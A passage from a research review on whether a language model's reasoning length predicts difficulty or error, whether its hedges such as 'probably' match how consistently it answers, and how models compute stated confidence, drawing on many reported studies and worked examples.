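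This is good evidence that much of the text was not needed to get the answer. It is weaker evidence against length as a sign of difficulty, because a model could write more on hard problems even if the extra text doesn't help. The addition result may also have arisen because the two kinds of sum are equally easy for some models, which can add two-digit numbers without writing any steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 and 59.

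The effort setting doesn't seem to affect how closely the length of a model's reasoning tracks human response times. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two sizes of GPT-OSS on six tasks at three effort levels and found about the same match at each level. They conclude that the setting limits how much a model can write rather than scaling its effort on every problem.

A model can also reason at greater length on an easier problem. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 either squared a number or added numbers and then squared the result. R1 wrote far more when it only had to square, even though the two-step task also includes squaring and R1 was less accurate on that task.

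### Mazes without walls

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied the question with mazes. They could measure difficulty exactly because they defined it as the number of operations the A* algorithm needs to solve a maze. They belong to the Arizona State group that trained models on swapped maze traces, and they again used a small model and A*.

The model learned from 500,000 mazes, all generated by one method, each with its A* trace and a correct path. It then solved 80% of new mazes of the same type, and its traces were longer on mazes where A* needed more operations. On mazes generated by other methods, trace length was only weakly related to the number of A* operations, and on one type it was unrelated.

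The researchers then gave the model 100 grids with no obstacles. It found a valid path in only 5 of them, and some of its traces ran to the 32,000-token limit without reaching a solution. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data rather than on how much computation it requires.

Open grids are easy for a person but hard for a model that fails on 95 of 100 of them. The A* count measures how hard a problem is for A*, so the long traces may still have reflected difficulty for the model. A user who saw one of these traces would have been right to distrust the answer, even though the problem was not complex.

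We can't infer much from this model about how often large models behave this way. It was trained on only one type of maze, and purely by imitation. Large models train on a huge variety of text, and developers usually go on to reward them for correct answers, so few problems would be as unfamiliar to them as an open grid was to this model. But the experiment shows that trace length can correlate with difficulty on familiar problems without doing so on unfamiliar ones. A strong correlation on standard tests, which resemble a lot of training data, may therefore not extend to an unusual question.

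### More of the same, or a different process

A longer trace might mean that the model repeated the same kind of work for longer, or that it worked differently. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, looked for a difference in the hidden states. Each hidden state at a given layer can be treated as a point in space, so the states along a trace form a path. They measured how direct this path was:

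directness = distance from the first point to the last ÷ total distance travelled

Someone who walks 3 km east and 4 km north has travelled 7 km but is only 5 km from the start, which gives a directness of 5/7, or about 0.71. Longer paths tend to be less direct for mechanical reasons. For example, a walker who takes *N* random steps typically ends up about √*N* steps from the start, so directness is around 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400.

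This makes raw comparisons misleading. Harder problems had less direct paths, but they also had longer traces. When Gjølbye and colleagues removed the part of directness that length could predict, harder problems had more direct paths. The table gives the median correlation between difficulty and directness after this correction, for six reasoning models and the ordinary models matched with them.

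| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Logic (Boolean satisfiability) | +0.26 | +0.24 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |

In programming, reasoning models seem to process hard problems differently, not only for longer. The evidence for this is much weaker in mathematics, and in logic ordinary models showed nearly the same pattern. It is also unclear what a direct path means for the quality of the reasoning. The result mainly shows that reasoning length is a crude summary of what happens inside a model and can distort other measurements.

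### Right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle

Even if models and people spend longer on the same problems, they may differ in which attempts take longest. A person who is stuck may give up quickly, while a model may keep writing. Wang looked for this difference by reanalysing de Varda and colleagues' data on three of the tasks.

Telling whether longer reasoning means a harder problem or a weaker answer requires two comparisons. The first is across puzzles, to see whether those that take people longer also get longer traces. The second is between right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as in this invented example with 20 human attempts.

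| Puzzle | Right attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, averaging 60 seconds | 2, averaging 50 seconds |
| Hard | 3, averaging 120 seconds | 7, averaging 100 seconds |
| Both together | 11, averaging 76 seconds | 9, averaging 89 seconds |

Right attempts took longer than wrong ones on each puzzle, but they look faster overall because most of them were on the easy puzzle, which was quick. To avoid this, Wang's main analysis measures how far right and wrong attempts depart from each puzzle's own baseline.

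The largest dataset contained 400 ARC puzzles. Across these puzzles, the rank correlation between trace length and human time was between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relationship. If the times and lengths follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, then given two random puzzles, a model has about a 55% to 60% chance of writing more on the one that takes people longer, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate reasoning trace, had a correlation of −0.05.

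The gap between right and wrong attempts was far larger. Wang measured it with Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average log length when wrong − average log length when right) ÷ standard deviation

For the four models with the most data, *d* ranged from 1.47 to 3.13. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a random wrong trace would be longer than a random right one 85% to 99% of the time. For people, *d* was −0.10, so their right and wrong attempts took about the same time.

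Much of the difference in length between the models' wrong and right traces came from difficulty, since hard puzzles produced both longer traces and more errors. Across all puzzles, wrong traces were typically about 2.2 times as long as right ones, but on the same puzzle they were only about 26% longer. For people, comparing attempts on the same puzzle revealed the opposite pattern, with successful attempts about 27% longer than failed ones.

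People's edits to the grids help explain this. They typically made 16 edits in the quickest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. Some people apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed.

Results on the other tasks were less consistent. On short puzzles about physical and social situations, people and models differed in the same way as on ARC. On a test of relational reasoning, the models' traces were longer for correct answers when Wang analysed the models alone, but longer for wrong answers when the analysis used a shared baseline for models and people. Each model made only five to eight errors on this test, so neither result is very reliable.

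Wang also compared the wording of right and wrong traces. On the ARC puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, after accounting for the puzzle, the model and the length of the trace. The count included words such as "wait" and "hmm". A wrong trace of 10,000 characters would therefore contain about four more hedges than a right one, a difference few readers would notice. In the relational test, wrong traces contained more repetition.

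One weakness of the data is that each model tried each puzzle only once, so the right and wrong traces Wang compares for the same puzzle come from different models.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, avoided this problem by collecting 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models. They used 300 competition mathematics questions and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. From the length of each trace, they subtracted the model's average length on that question, so that a trace counted as long only relative to the model's other traces on the same question. For most models, shorter traces led to the right answer more often, particularly on harder mathematics questions. On easier ones the pattern was mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

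Abandoned work was a better predictor than length. Feng and colleagues had another model draw each trace as a diagram of steps and mark the ones that led nowhere, then calculated

failed-step fraction = abandoned steps ÷ all steps

A trace with 5 of its 20 steps in dead ends would score 0.25. In all ten models, correct answers tended to come from traces with lower scores. Cutting the dead ends out of wrong traces and letting the model continue raised accuracy significantly. A failed idea can therefore cause errors in later reasoning even after the model has moved on from it, which is one way a long trace can produce a weaker answer.

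### Why a model keeps writing

Wang explains the difference between people and models with a rule from decision theory. Further thought is worthwhile as long as

expected improvement in the answer > cost of another step

A person who sees little hope of solving a puzzle can stop and use the time for something else. A model may have learned to keep going because another step still seems likely to help, or because its training penalized long outputs very little.

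In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation. If developers reward only correct answers, as DeepSeek largely did with R1-Zero, extra text doesn't reduce the model's reward. They present a proof that under such a reward the best strategy has no finite average length. In their mathematical model, an answer is right once *K* steps have succeeded, and each attempted step succeeds with probability *p*.

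The proof's conclusion is too strong, because endless reasoning is the best strategy only for a model that can never be sure it has finished. A model that could tell when it had completed *K* steps could stop there, after *K* ÷ *p* attempts on average, and always be right. With *K* = 3 and *p* = 0.5, that is six attempts. The proof does show that rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to be brief, which may help explain why models often keep writing after their answer has stopped changing.

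### Predicting errors from length

Zhai and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with trace length. They took 150 problems from MATH-500, collected three traces per problem from each model, and sorted each model's 450 traces into ten equal groups, from shortest to longest.

| Group | DeepSeek-R1: average words | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B: average words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
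| 2 | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 93.3% | 1,013 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 322 | 93.3% | 1,674 | 77.8% |
| 5 | 403 | 84.4% | 2,043 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 534 | 84.4% | 2,412 | 75.6% |
| 7 | 758 | 84.4% | 2,901 | 71.1% |
| 8 | 1,359 | 80.0% | 3,887 | 75.6% |
| 9 | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

R1 answered correctly 93% of the time when its reasoning traces were of moderate length, but only 44% of the time when they were longest. Qwen3 was correct in 84% of its longest traces. Zhai and colleagues infer that an unusually long trace is a sign of trouble in R1, but that Qwen3's long traces are a matter of style.

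The table supports this only in part. Qwen3's accuracy averaged 94% in its three shortest groups and 76% in the other seven, so trace length also helped predict its accuracy, though not among the longest traces. Each group has only 45 traces, and the long groups probably contain more of the hard problems.

The reported limit of 8,192 tokens per trace may also have exaggerated the contrast. Mathematical text often needs well over one token per word, so many of R1's longest traces may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. Qwen3's longest traces averaged 8,898 words, which is too long to fit within the limit, so it apparently did not apply to both models in the same way.

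Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how well an answer's length predicts whether it is wrong, using eight models, five sets of questions and eight answers to each question. On MATH-500, wrong answers tended to be longer, and length separated them from right ones with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929. The AUROC reached 0.965 on another set of competition problems.

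Length was much less useful on other kinds of question. Its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 across all the open-ended mathematics sets, but from 0.521, which is close to chance, to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. For every model, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four sets than on MATH-500, and of all the signals Althoubi compared, length transferred worst to other question sets.

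Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly, and nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from knowledge. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among four options. If it is right 38.6% of the time, as Gemma 3 12B was on GPQA-Diamond, then

share it knows = (0.386 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.18

The model knows the answers to 18% of the questions. It guesses on the other 82% and gets a quarter of those right, so about 53% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that no signal could then reach an AUROC above 0.735.

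Length predicted errors just as well for models without reasoning training. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off, and two Gemma models that had no reasoning training. On MATH-500, the average AUROC was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. An earlier study by Devic and colleagues had found length more informative in reasoning models and attributed this to their training. Althoubi thinks the type of question matters more, because length can only be informative on tests where it varies a lot.

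Other signs of doubt may partly reflect length, since longer texts contain more hedges. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedges in an answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the effect of length, this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. But Wang found more hedging in failed ARC traces than in successful ones of similar length, so hedges may carry some information beyond length on certain tasks.

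A model's hidden states seem to help predict errors beyond what the length of its reasoning can predict. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) identified directions in the hidden states that separate words of doubt from words of certainty. They measured how strongly the state at the end of a trace pointed towards doubt, and combined this with the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions into a single score. The score predicted errors better than established methods in three reasoning models, even after controlling for length. Pushing the hidden states in these directions could make a model hesitate over simple questions, which suggests that the directions affect its behaviour.

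Outside mathematics, the link between length and error is often slight. *How AI agents search* (2026) examined models that answer questions by running a series of searches. Correct answers usually came from shorter searches with less repetition, but the differences were mostly small and did not appear for every system. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on surgery exam questions it got right and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong. The two ranges overlapped so much that the time o3 took on a single question would be a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

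### Three reasons for one long trace

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many routes through a museum visit each of its nine rooms exactly once, and it writes 3,000 words before answering. As a rough approximation, three things multiply to give this length:

length = model's usual length × effect of the question × effect of this attempt

The table shows three invented chatbots that each wrote 3,000 words on the museum question, for different reasons.

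| Chatbot | Usual trace | Other attempts at this question | Likely reason for 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 words | About 3,000 words | The question is hard for it |
| B | 500 words | About 500 words | This attempt went badly |
| C | 3,000 words | About 3,000 words | It is wordy |

The user has reason to check chatbot A's answer, because models make more mistakes on questions that are hard for them, but the length doesn't show whether this attempt succeeded. With B, one of the shorter attempts is probably more likely to be correct. The length of C's 3,000 words isn't evidence of whether its answer is correct.

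A trace length that is typical for one model can be a warning sign for another. In Zhai and colleagues' data, a trace of about 2,500 words would be among the longest fifth of R1's traces, where R1 was right about half the time. For Qwen3, that length would be close to the middle, where accuracy was about 76%.

To tell the three cases apart, a user would need to know how much the model usually writes on similar questions at the same effort setting, and how much it writes when asked this question again. A single conversation provides neither. Asking again in a few fresh conversations would help with the second and also show whether the answers agree. Althoubi found agreement to be the best single predictor of correctness, ahead of length. But agreement is a little less reassuring with reasoning on, because reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. When Qwen3-8B gave two wrong answers to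 the same MATH-500 problem, they matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off.

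## Whether "I think" and "probably" match a model's own consistency

Asking a chatbot the same question several times shows how consistent its answer is, but few people will do that for a museum's opening date. They are more likely to go by the wording of a single answer. If a model hedged when its answers varied and spoke plainly when they agreed, people could judge its consistency from that wording without repeating the question. Researchers have tested whether models do this by comparing how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it.

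### Scoring an answer claim by claim

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the usual method, which splits an answer into separate claims because a model may hedge only some of them. In the paper's example, a model calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure."

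Each claim gets two numbers between 0 and 1. One is its intrinsic confidence, estimated from repeated answers. The other is its decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by the wording. The score for the whole answer is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence| over all claims

Suppose the claim that Obama is a politician has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1.0, while his year of birth has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the answer scores 0.8. The model lost points for hedging too much on the year of birth, but the penalty would have been the same if its decisiveness had exceeded its confidence by 0.4.

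A second language model usually rates how decisive the wording is, and researchers check its ratings against what people say hedges mean. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses a survey in which the median reading was 90% for "highly likely", 75% for "we believe", 70% for "probably" and 50% for "about even", though individuals varied.

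The ratings in the 2024 study may have been poor. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied the study's rating method to 300 hedged answers and found that the results correlated with human ratings at only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for its own method. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of 1,622 sentences. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, given the 2024 study's instructions, typically missed these ratings by 17 to 20 points out of 100. A small model trained for the task missed by about 7, but the researchers had first discarded ratings far from the average, which made the rest easier to predict.

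### Why researchers average across confidence levels

A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for any model that usually gives the same answer when asked again. If a model never hedges and its average confidence is 0.9, its average faithfulness is also 0.9, even though its wording never changes with its confidence.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results with equal weight. They call this cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. A model that never hedges scores about 0.95 in the most confident bin, about 0.05 in the least confident one, and 0.5 overall.

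In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues put current models at 0.5 to 0.7 and describe this as weak alignment. They treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. That is right for a model that never hedges, but a model can score higher by using the same hedge every time. If every answer reads as having probability *d*, then

cMFG = 1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) ÷ 2

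| Wording of every answer | Reads as | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 100% | 0.50 |
| "Highly likely" | 90% | 0.59 |
| "We believe" | 75% | 0.69 |
| "Probably" | 70% | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 50% | 0.75 |

None of these five chatbots would help a user decide which answers to check, yet their scores cover the whole range reported for real models. A cMFG of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges more when it is less confident. Papers should report cMFG alongside the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

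### How models score

*MetaFaith* reports both for 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without any instruction to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often didn't hedge at all, even when their answers varied a great deal. With the best of several prompts for each question set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. But across the question sets, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence for 14 of the 16 models. Much of the improvement may have come from hedging more often rather than from hedging the less consistent answers.

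Tao and colleagues tested some newer models, but they compared hedges with the correctness of the answers rather than their consistency. The table gives the AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The last column shows how well a measure based on repeated sampling did on the same task, where the researchers ran it.

| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, when told to hedge | Repeated sampling |
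|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.504 | 0.659 | 0.820 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.731 |

GPT-5's wording gave almost no indication of when it was wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4's became quite informative once it was prompted to hedge. These figures count a refusal as zero confidence, so some of the differences may come from how readily each model declines to answer. For GPT-OSS and Llama, repeated sampling revealed much more about errors than the hedges did. Tao and colleagues also report that GPT-5's hedges improved substantially when it reasoned before answering.

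### A private meaning for each hedge

These comparisons assume that a model uses "probably" the way people do, but it might have its own consistent usage. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it would give the same answer 95% of the time, most people would misread it, but a regular user could learn what it meant.

Liu and Cohan tested this possibility. They define the marker internal confidence of a hedge as the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences in which a model uses it on a given task. Suppose a model writes "I think" in three sentences, with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4:

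marker internal confidence = (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.6

A user who knew this figure could read "I think" as 60%. They would be off by 30, 10 and 20 percentage points on the three sentences, an average error of 20 points. A smaller average error means the hedge has a more consistent meaning.

The study covered 13 models and 11 datasets, mostly of factual and science questions. The researchers told each model to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence, and estimated its confidence in each sentence from 20 further answers. They treated each hedge as a marker, and the absence of a hedge as another. They calculated the model's average confidence for each marker on one set of questions, then measured how far that average was from its confidence when it used the same marker on new questions.

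For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same task and 0.26 on questions from a different task. The 0.11 partly reflects the imprecision of estimates from 20 samples. Even if a model used "probably" only for answers it would repeat exactly 70% of the time, random variation would produce an average error of about 0.08. The 0.26 is a problem for users, because someone who worked out from history questions that GPT-5's "probably" meant 70% could be off by 26 points on average on science questions.

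Task difficulty seems to account for part of the shift. Across datasets, the confidence behind a given hedge correlated with GPT-5's accuracy (0.63), so the same hedge tended to go with more consistent answers on tasks where the model did well.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of the 13 models, at 0.08 within a task and 0.12 across tasks. But its hedges also differed least from each other in average confidence, and a hedge can have a steady meaning because it means nearly the same as every other hedge. The standard deviation of these averages was about 8% of their mean, compared with 16% for GPT-5. If the mean were 0.8, a typical Gemini hedge would fall between about 0.74 and 0.86.

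Liu and Cohan also checked whether each model ranked its hedges in the same order on different tasks. Qwen3-32B had an average rank correlation of 0.88, but this fell to 0.27 when they removed sentences without hedges. The correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, but it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

A small example shows how unhedged sentences can have this effect. Suppose a model's markers, from least to most confident, have these orders on two tasks:

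- History: "I think", "probably", "likely", no hedge
- Science: "likely", "I think", "probably", no hedge

The rank correlation is 0.4 with all four markers and −0.5 with only the three hedges. The model's unhedged sentences are the most consistent on both tasks, but the three hedges don't rank in a stable order. So for most of the models in the published comparison, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has.

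Models also hedged when their intrinsic confidence was high, and the gap between a hedge's ordinary meaning and the model's confidence was largest in these cases. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use these hedges automatically. The prompt may have encouraged hedging regardless of confidence, because it told the models to give only a "hedged answer".

### Choosing a word for a known probability

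To hedge faithfully, a model needs some information about its own confidence and must then choose words that fit it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the second step separately by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts for events such as floods and allergic reactions. Each model had to pick one of seven likelihood labels, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and a label from a second seven-point scale for how certain the forecast itself was.

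The models usually picked the same label when they were given the same forecast again, but their labels did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially when they described the certainty of a forecast. Giving the models the exact figures instead of 100 raw samples did not fix this. A model may therefore hedge poorly even when it has good information about its own confidence.

The word "miscalibrated" makes the result sound worse than it is. The score penalised models for leaving labels unused, but the supplied likelihoods all ranged from 5% to 95%, so a model could reasonably avoid "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". Most of the nine models were also small, with four to eight billion parameters. And Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did not test whether models can express a state they have to detect in themselves, which may differ from putting a supplied number into words.

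### Is repeated sampling a fair measure of belief?

All the faithfulness scores depend on intrinsic confidence, which has a clear practical meaning. When a model expresses confidence faithfully, the user can infer that it would probably give the same answer if asked again (Yona et al., 2026). Outsiders can also measure intrinsic confidence in commercial models, because doing so requires no access to the hidden states.

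The measured confidence depends on how the further answers are scored and collected. Suppose that out of 20 further answers, 12 support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 don't mention it. The 2024 formula counts only contradictions, which gives a confidence of 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. *MetaFaith*, like Liu and Cohan, counts an answer that doesn't mention the claim as half a contradiction, which gives 0.7. *MetaFaith* also reports collecting its further answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random. An unlikely answer found this way can count as much as a very likely one.

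Answers can also vary for reasons other than uncertainty. If a museum opened to members in 1961 and to the public in 1962, a model that had learned both dates might give either when asked when it opened. Yona and colleagues excluded ambiguous questions from their 2024 paper for this reason, but users often ask them. In their later paper, they note that a single number can't distinguish a question with two readings from a fact the model hasn't learned, and that the two cases call for different replies.

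Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared three ways of estimating confidence on the same reasoning traces. One used sampling, one used the probabilities of the next tokens, and one used those probabilities and also hidden states. Because two traces rarely have matching steps, they sampled one step at a time. They kept the trace up to that step, generated ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

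Across whole traces, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated by sampling. Depending on the estimate used, a researcher could conclude that the hedging in models' reasoning matches their confidence fairly well or hardly at all.

Neither estimate is obviously the right one. Token probabilities respond to wording, since a phrase such as "Hmm, maybe" can continue in many ways. They may therefore match the tone of a trace without reflecting doubt about its content. Sampling from the middle of a trace can make the next step look certain even after an error, because every continuation may build on a wrong intermediate result that the model has already written. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty for their words to express.

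Their comparison of models before and after reasoning training is more robust, because two of the estimates mostly agree. They compared the ordinary chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results on graduate-level questions.

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from hidden states | Confidence from token probabilities |
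|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chat | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen, chat | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Both models sounded far less sure after training, but only one of the four confidence figures fell, and it fell much less than decisiveness did. This fits the evidence that models pick up words such as "wait" by imitating traces that contain them. Gani and colleagues scored the reasoning rather than the final answer, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding that GPT-5's final hedges improved when it reasoned.

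For short factual answers, repeated sampling still seems a reasonable way to estimate how settled a model is on an answer. Calling that answer a belief claims more, because people expect a belief to respond to evidence and guide other judgements, and agreement among samples shows neither. In long reasoning, the estimates disagree so much that any result relying on one of them is provisional.

### The case for hedging instead of withholding

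Most users want to know whether the museum opened in 1961, not how consistently the model gives that answer. Yona and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that a hedge should still reflect the model's own state, because models can't reliably identify which of their answers are wrong.

They support this with the simulation in which cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. The confidence scores for its 25,000 imaginary answers were almost perfectly calibrated, but those of right and wrong answers overlapped a great deal. For 100 questions, the figures are roughly as follows.

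| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown | 75 | 36 |
| Wrong answers shown | 25 | 5 |
| Answers withheld | 0 | 59 |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including unanswered ones. Of the 41 answers still shown, about 12% are wrong. Lowering that error rate to 5% with the same score distributions would mean withholding about 97% of the correct answers.

Yona and colleagues propose that the model should show all 100 answers and word each one according to its confidence. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, withholding them loses the roughly 60% that are correct, while stating them all flatly misleads the user about the other 40%. Hedging keeps the correct answers and warns the user that any of them could be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who makes clear which diagnoses are firm and which are guesses.

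They also argue that models can, in principle, hedge faithfully. A model only has to detect its own confidence and express it in words, whereas determining whether an answer is true would require information about the world that it may not have. A model with a search engine still needs this ability, because it has to decide when to search and how much weight to give a result that contradicts what it has learned.

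The proposal is persuasive as an account of honest wording, but the claim that it removes the trade-off goes too far. Hedges based on the same confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as the scores do. To be misled on at most 5% of the questions, a user who accepted only the most confident answers would still have to reject the same 52% of correct ones. However, hedges let the user choose how much confidence to require. They might accept an answer given with 60% confidence for a pub quiz but look it up for a school trip.

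### Errors that a model repeats

Faithful hedging protects users least when a model is consistently wrong. If a model always gives 1961 for a museum that opened in 1963, the flat statement "It opened in 1961" gets a perfect faithfulness score. If readers take "I think it was 1961" to mean 70% confidence, it scores only 0.7, although it would serve the user better.

Yona and colleagues accept this limit, and how much it weakens their case depends on how common such errors are. In Althoubi's tests with reasoning on, about half of Qwen3-8B's pairs of wrong answers to the same mathematics problem matched. Even in the simulation, where confidence is calibrated by design, 25 of every 100 answers would be wrong, and about 3 of those would be among the 28 most confident. A faithful hedge would express about 89% confidence in each of those 28 answers.

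Training can make the problem worse. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that the tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot makes it concentrate on fewer answers and become overconfident. If tuning made a model answer 1961 every time instead of 70% of the time, stating 1961 without a hedge would become faithful to the model's consistency but no more likely to be true. Lowering the temperature would have the same effect. cMFG averages across confidence levels, so a developer can't raise the score just by making a model repeat itself, but this doesn't help the person reading the answer.

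That person can't find such an error by asking the same chatbot again, because it will give 1961 each time. They would have to check the date with a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as the museum.

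## How a model arrives at a stated confidence, and how training changes it

A user could also ask the chatbot how sure it is that the museum opened in 1961. If it replies "80%", it may have assessed that answer, or it may only be giving a number that often follows such a question. Researchers have looked inside models to find out which happens. They have also used prompts and training to make stated confidence and hedges more informative.

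### A judgement stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. The researchers collected Gemma's short answers to trivia questions and put each question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon. Gemma wrote its rating after the colon.

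Gemma might compute its confidence only at the colon, after processing the request for a rating. Or it might assess the answer immediately, store the result and retrieve it later. The line break can help distinguish these explanations because it comes before the request, and the hidden state there depends only on the text up to that point.

The researchers first used activation steering, which changes a hidden state and measures the effect on the output. They found a direction in which hidden states differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added it at one token and one layer:

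new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction

A push towards high confidence at the line break raised Gemma's rating, and a push towards low confidence lowered it. These effects were largest at layers 21 to 25. Pushes at the final colon also changed the rating, but had the largest effects at layers 30 to 35. Pushes at the token just after the line break had no effect. This pattern is consistent with a judgement that forms at the line break and reaches the colon in later layers.

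The second test, activation patching, had three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save its hidden states.
2. Run it again with the answer's tokens replaced by an average over other examples, so that the model can't assess the answer. Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class.
3. Copy one saved hidden state into the damaged run and see whether the rating recovers.

Restoring the original state at the line break recovered part of the original confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the state at the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but this is less informative because the model computes its rating directly from that state.

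The hidden state at the line break might store the answer itself rather than a judgement about it. To check, the researchers copied that state from a low-confidence answer into the run for a high-confidence answer to a different question. This lowered Gemma's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had less effect.

Finally, they used a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9 and cut the colon off from certain earlier tokens. Cutting it off from the line break changed up to about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Cutting it off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model doesn't seem to reassess the answer at the colon.

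Still, the loss of the line break left about four in five ratings unchanged, and it had no effect with a longer prompt. The information may also travel through the instructions in between. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, it was also spread across the reasoning trace. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe the stored judgement as the dominant route but not the only one.

This is good evidence that Gemma doesn't simply make up a rating when asked. The hidden state at the line break also explained 38% of the variation in ratings, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the rating reflects how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings were no better than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75).

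"Self-assessment" may also suggest too much, because the process is more like grading an answer than remembering how hard it was to produce. If a person had typed the same answer, Gemma would have the same hidden state at the line break, since the preceding text would be identical.

### Stated confidence and likely accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a weaker connection between confidence and accuracy in smaller models. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe relies on a direction in the model's hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. The hidden states contained information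 about likely accuracy, but the stated confidence seemed to depend mostly on something else.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B in one direction lowered its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18%, and steering it in the other direction raised the average to 86%.

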